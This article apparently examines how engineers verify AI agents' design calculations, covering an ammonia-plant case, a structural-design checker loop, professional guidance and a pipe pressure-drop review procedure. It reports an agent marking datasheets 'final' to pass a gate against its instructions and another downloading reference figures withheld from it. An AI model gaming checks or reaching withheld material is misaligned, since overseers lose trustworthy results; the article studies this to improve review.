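| Faults planted | Number | Caught | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
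| Written with knowledge of the rules | 19 | 19 | Caught: a pipe enlarged in the line list but not on the drawing |
| Written without seeing the rules | 12 | 4 | Missed: a relief valve set above its vessel's design pressure |
| Implausible values that contradict no rule | 4 | 0 | Missed: an operating pressure ten times too low on a pump datasheet |

The first row shows that the rules work on the faults they target. The second is a better guide to how they would handle a new mistake, because a separate agent session wrote those 12 faults using a copy of the design from which Schweidtmann had removed the checks, the skills and the reviews. The checks caught 4 of the 12, but one of the four appeared only as an information message, which would not have blocked the change. With only 12 faults from one session, the estimate is imprecise, and the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from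 about 10% to 65%.

Of the eight faults that the checks missed in that row, five triggered a notice that a file had changed or needed another review. Schweidtmann rightly doesn't count such a notice as catching the fault. The notice appears because somebody edited a finished design, so the same mistake in a first draft would probably have triggered nothing. The other three faults, including a valve changed to open if its control system failed, triggered no message.

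An equivalent error on the pipe project would be entering a roughness of 0.045 mm in the input sheet, the script and the report. The files would all agree, so only a comparison with P-12 would catch the error.

Agents also reviewed each other's work in the ammonia case. In 26 review sessions, they recorded 93 findings, two of them serious, and sent work back 13 times. Some findings concerned engineering judgement that no rule covered. For example, the design used heat-transfer coefficients for gases near atmospheric pressure in a part of the plant that runs at about 150 bar. These reviews were useful, but the reviewers ran on the same model as the designers, so they may well have missed the same problems.

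### A clean check on an unfinished change

In a further test, Schweidtmann asked one unattended agent to raise the ammonia plant's capacity by 20%, to 1,800 tonnes a day, and to update the files to match. The run took 49 minutes and cost $8.55. The agent increased the feed, reran the simulation and updated equipment duties, control settings and costs. Another agent had listed 161 files that the increase should affect, and the first agent changed 128 of them. The checks then reported no errors.

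However, the drawings, pipes, vessels and layout still described the 1,500-tonne design. The agent estimated that gas in 36 pipes would exceed its design speed, but no rule compares the flow in a pipe with the pipe's size. The estimated cost of the ammonia fell from €688 to €674 per tonne, partly because the vessels and columns kept their old dimensions and therefore their old prices.

The agent disclosed all of this and wrote that it would not trust the costs. Two of the project's *gates*, the sets of checks that each design stage must pass, had passed before the change but now failed because earlier reviews were out of date. An engineer could have learned that the work was unfinished from the agent's report or the list of gates, but not from the error count alone. Schweidtmann had described the budget as tight, so the agent might have done more with a larger one.

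The pipe could end up in the same state. Rerunning the script at the higher speed would replace 110.3 kPa with 157.6 kPa and clear the out-of-date warning. If the project had already bought a pump with 115 kPa available for friction, that pump would stay on the equipment list until a person or an automated check compared 115 kPa with 157.6 kPa.

A gate can also measure something that the agent controls. One gate required a datasheet marked "final" for every item of equipment. During the original design work, an agent job marked the datasheets final so that the gate would count them, although its skill required completed datasheets to remain drafts until somebody checked them. A reviewer agent caught this. The behaviour wasn't general, since eight other jobs followed the brief by stopping and reporting a problem instead of relaxing a gate. An office can prevent it by letting only the reviewer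 set the "final" mark.

### How far the ammonia case goes

These results come from one plant, designed once, on a platform whose developer also ran the evaluation. Ammonia production is among the best-documented processes in chemical engineering, so this case provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones. Reviewer agents accepted the changes, and no independent engineer has examined the design. The platform is meant to reserve approval for people but doesn't yet enforce this.

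Schweidtmann also didn't run the same agent without the skills and tools, so the case can't show how much they improved the work. It does show that agents can keep a large set of engineering files linked and labelled, and it gives unusually specific examples of errors that the checks missed.

### Checks inside the working loop

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (August 2026) compares results with and without a checker. Agents running DeepSeek V4 design beams, trusses and frames from a written request. A finite-element solver calculates the deflections and stresses by dividing each structure into small pieces, and the checker compares them with limits from design codes. If a beam exceeds its deflection limit by 21%, the next prompt includes that figure and an instruction to increase the beam's depth or use a stronger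 material. The loop can repeat up to ten times.

| Structure | Cases | Compliant without the loop | Compliant with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beams | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever beams | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beams | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Trusses | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frames | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 44 | 56.8% | 98.6% |

The researchers ran every case ten times in each condition. They also tried a single prompt and a single agent with all the tools, and both scored 56.8%. The improvement therefore came from sending the checker's findings back to the model. About six runs with this feedback loop failed, all on frames whose layout the loop couldn't change. The system marked those designs as failed and listed the remaining violations.

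The checker that ended the loop also produced the 98.6% score, so the score shows only that the agents could nearly always satisfy this checker. If the checker omitted a limit, all 44 cases could pass without meeting it. A test with faults written by someone who hadn't seen the rules, like the one in *ChemE-as-Code*, would help show how much the checker misses. The researchers leave a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work.

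After certain checks fail, the system looks up the relevant code clause and adds it to the report. Compliance stayed at 100% when this step was removed in a nine-case test, so a clause number beside a result is weak evidence that the clause determined it. The citations do make a report easier to trace.

Before solving, the system draws the structure with its supports and loads and asks the user to confirm it. The user could then catch errors that the solver would not detect, such as the agent mistaking a beam's total length for its span. The experiments used scripted replies instead of real users, so they don't show how often people would catch such mistakes.

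The mechanical engineering library, by Chandrasekhar and colleagues, attaches a check to each calculation instead of running one checker over the whole design. A stress analysis must come with a hand calculation, for example, and if a check fails or can't run, the agent must report the result as unverified. The library's skills, which include one for pipe pressure drop, prompt for the few inputs that would change the decision and use defaults for the rest, so an office would have to make sure no default replaces a value from its own standard.

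Five case studies test parts of the library, and an independent rerun passed all 68 of the automated tests it could run. The rerun started the scripts directly, so it didn't test whether an agent would choose the right skill or follow its instructions. Chandrasekhar and colleagues leave a controlled comparison of the same agent with and without the skills to future work. Such skills could plausibly make engineering calculations more reliable, but that remains untested here.

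### What professional bodies ask

The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* guidance advises a checking engineer to treat a language model's output like a graduate's work. The checker should know the calculation process, keep the design code at hand and confirm that it contains each equation. Whoever used the model remains responsible for the quality of the work.

Once the designer issues the work for review, a competent chartered or licensed engineer must check it and accept responsibility. The guidance strongly discourages using a language model as the checker. For UK road and bridge designs that need an independent check, it also recommends that the design team record which model it used and that the checker avoid that model and any tool built on it. Many company tools are commercial models under another name and may miss the same errors. By this standard, the reviews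 in the ammonia case would not count as independent.

Other parts of the guidance are out of date. It advises engineers to have the model explain a calculation but to work through the numbers themselves, citing ChatGPT's June 2025 description of its weaknesses. A model's description of itself is not strong evidence, and the EngTrace scores show that current models are much better at arithmetic. The advice on checking doesn't depend on models being weak at arithmetic. However, an office that lets an agent run a verified script is departing from the guidance and should say so in its procedures.

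In September 2025, the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) announced five new ethics cases, including an advisory opinion on AI (NSPE, 2025). The NSPE Board of Ethical Review considered an engineer who used AI-assisted drafting tools to create design documents and reviewed the design "at a high level". It asked whether this was ethical and whether the engineer had to tell the client about the AI. The Board generally welcomes new technology as long as engineers use it professionally. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), an article on architectural practice, groups the opinion with guidance from several other US bodies. It finds a shared concern that AI doesn't displace professional judgement and that its output needs qualified human review appropriate to the work. It adds that none of these publications sets a single binding verification method for architects.

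State licensing rules give a better idea of how thorough the review has to be. In North Carolina, engineers who certify work must have direct control over it, "full professional knowledge" of it, and the authority to change or reject it throughout its development, according to a summary in training material from the state's transportation department (NCDOT, 2026). A quick look at an agent's final sheet seems unlikely to meet that standard. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI software as a tool that its rules don't directly ban.

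### An order of review for the person who signs

The steps below begin with the checks that could make later ones pointless. Nobody has tested the steps as a procedure, but each one addresses an error described earlier.

| Step | What to do for the pipe | Error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Governing standard and edition | Open P-12 and compare its revision with the one the project has adopted | 101.1 kPa, from a superseded revision with a 10% margin |
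| 2. Source of every input | Open each cited document at the cited place | 89.6 kPa, from a roughness that P-12 doesn't contain |
| 3. List of assumptions | Ask how far each one could move the result | A pump with 111 kPa available, approved when cold water could need 111.8 kPa |
| 4. Independent hand check | Estimate the answer without the agent's sheet | 91.9 kPa, from a missing margin |
| 5. Rerun | Run the saved script, then change one input and run it again | A script that ignores the roughness in the input sheet |

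The reviewer should get the standard from the office's controlled copy, since the agent's folder may contain the wrong revision. Legal 500 describes a hypothetical code study in which a language model combines the base code with another jurisdiction's amendment and cites a fire-resistance rule that doesn't exist in the adopted edition. The architect seals the documents without reading the rule because nobody is assigned to trace the citation. Every calculation should therefore have a named person responsible for tracing its citations.

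A program can search P-12 for "0.15" and save some time, but it may find the figure in the row for another material, so a person still has to confirm the row, the unit and the definition. The reviewer should also compare the value in the document with the one in the script.

A reviewer cannot give equal attention to every assumption when there are 135, as in the ammonia plant. Small changes to some assumptions can have large effects. In that plant's simulation, feeding 0.9% more air cut the ratio of hydrogen to nitrogen from 2.99 to 1.80 and raised the flow around the synthesis loop by a third. The agent should rank the assumptions by their effect on the result, and the reviewer should vary a few of the low-ranked ones to check the ranking.

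**Hand check.** A simple estimate is enough if it uses the reviewer's own reading of the standard. For the pipe, the reviewer can drop the Reynolds-number term from the friction formula, which gives the lowest friction factor possible in turbulent flow at a given roughness. With P-12's roughness and margin, the calculation is:

- Friction factor: 0.25 / [log₁₀(0.0015 / 3.7)]² = 0.0217.
- Pressure drop with the margin: 0.02173 × 2,000 × 2,000 × 1.2 = 104.3 kPa.

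The correct answer must be somewhat higher than the estimated minimum, and 110.3 kPa meets that test. The textbook answer of 74.7 kPa is too low, as are 89.6 kPa (wrong roughness) and 91.9 kPa (no margin). The estimate wouldn't rule out 131.3 kPa, which comes from adding the margin to the flow, but a result 26% above the minimum is reason enough to open the script. If the reviewer copied the roughness of 0.045 mm from the agent's sheet, the estimate would repeat the agent's mistake.

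The agent also must not have access to the figures used to check its result. Schweidtmann withheld published reference figures from the agents that designed the ammonia plant, but one of them searched for and downloaded the source document. He found no design value that had moved towards the reference figures, but couldn't rule out that they had influenced the design. The reviewer should keep their estimate out of the agent's folder until the agent has finished.

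When rerun, the saved script should reproduce the reported figure to the last digit shown. In *ChemE-as-Code*, repeated runs with the same software versions produced byte-identical files. The reviewer can then change the roughness in the input sheet to 0.26 mm. The result should rise to 125.1 kPa, and if it stays at 110.3 kPa, the script has a fixed value in its code. Having the agent redo the calculation tests whether it would choose the same method and inputs again, which is worth the time when the calculation is new to the office or an error would be expensive.

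The depth of the review should depend on how hard the result is to check and how much harm an error could do. The record should include the agent's contribution, the checks made, the documents used for them, the reviewer's name, the outcome and the exact revision of the files that the engineer approved. The safety study in the ammonia project records the revision of each drawing examined, so a later change to a drawing marks the study for another review. Similarly, if the water speed in the pipe calculation changes to 2.4 m/s after approval, the calculation should require a new signature.
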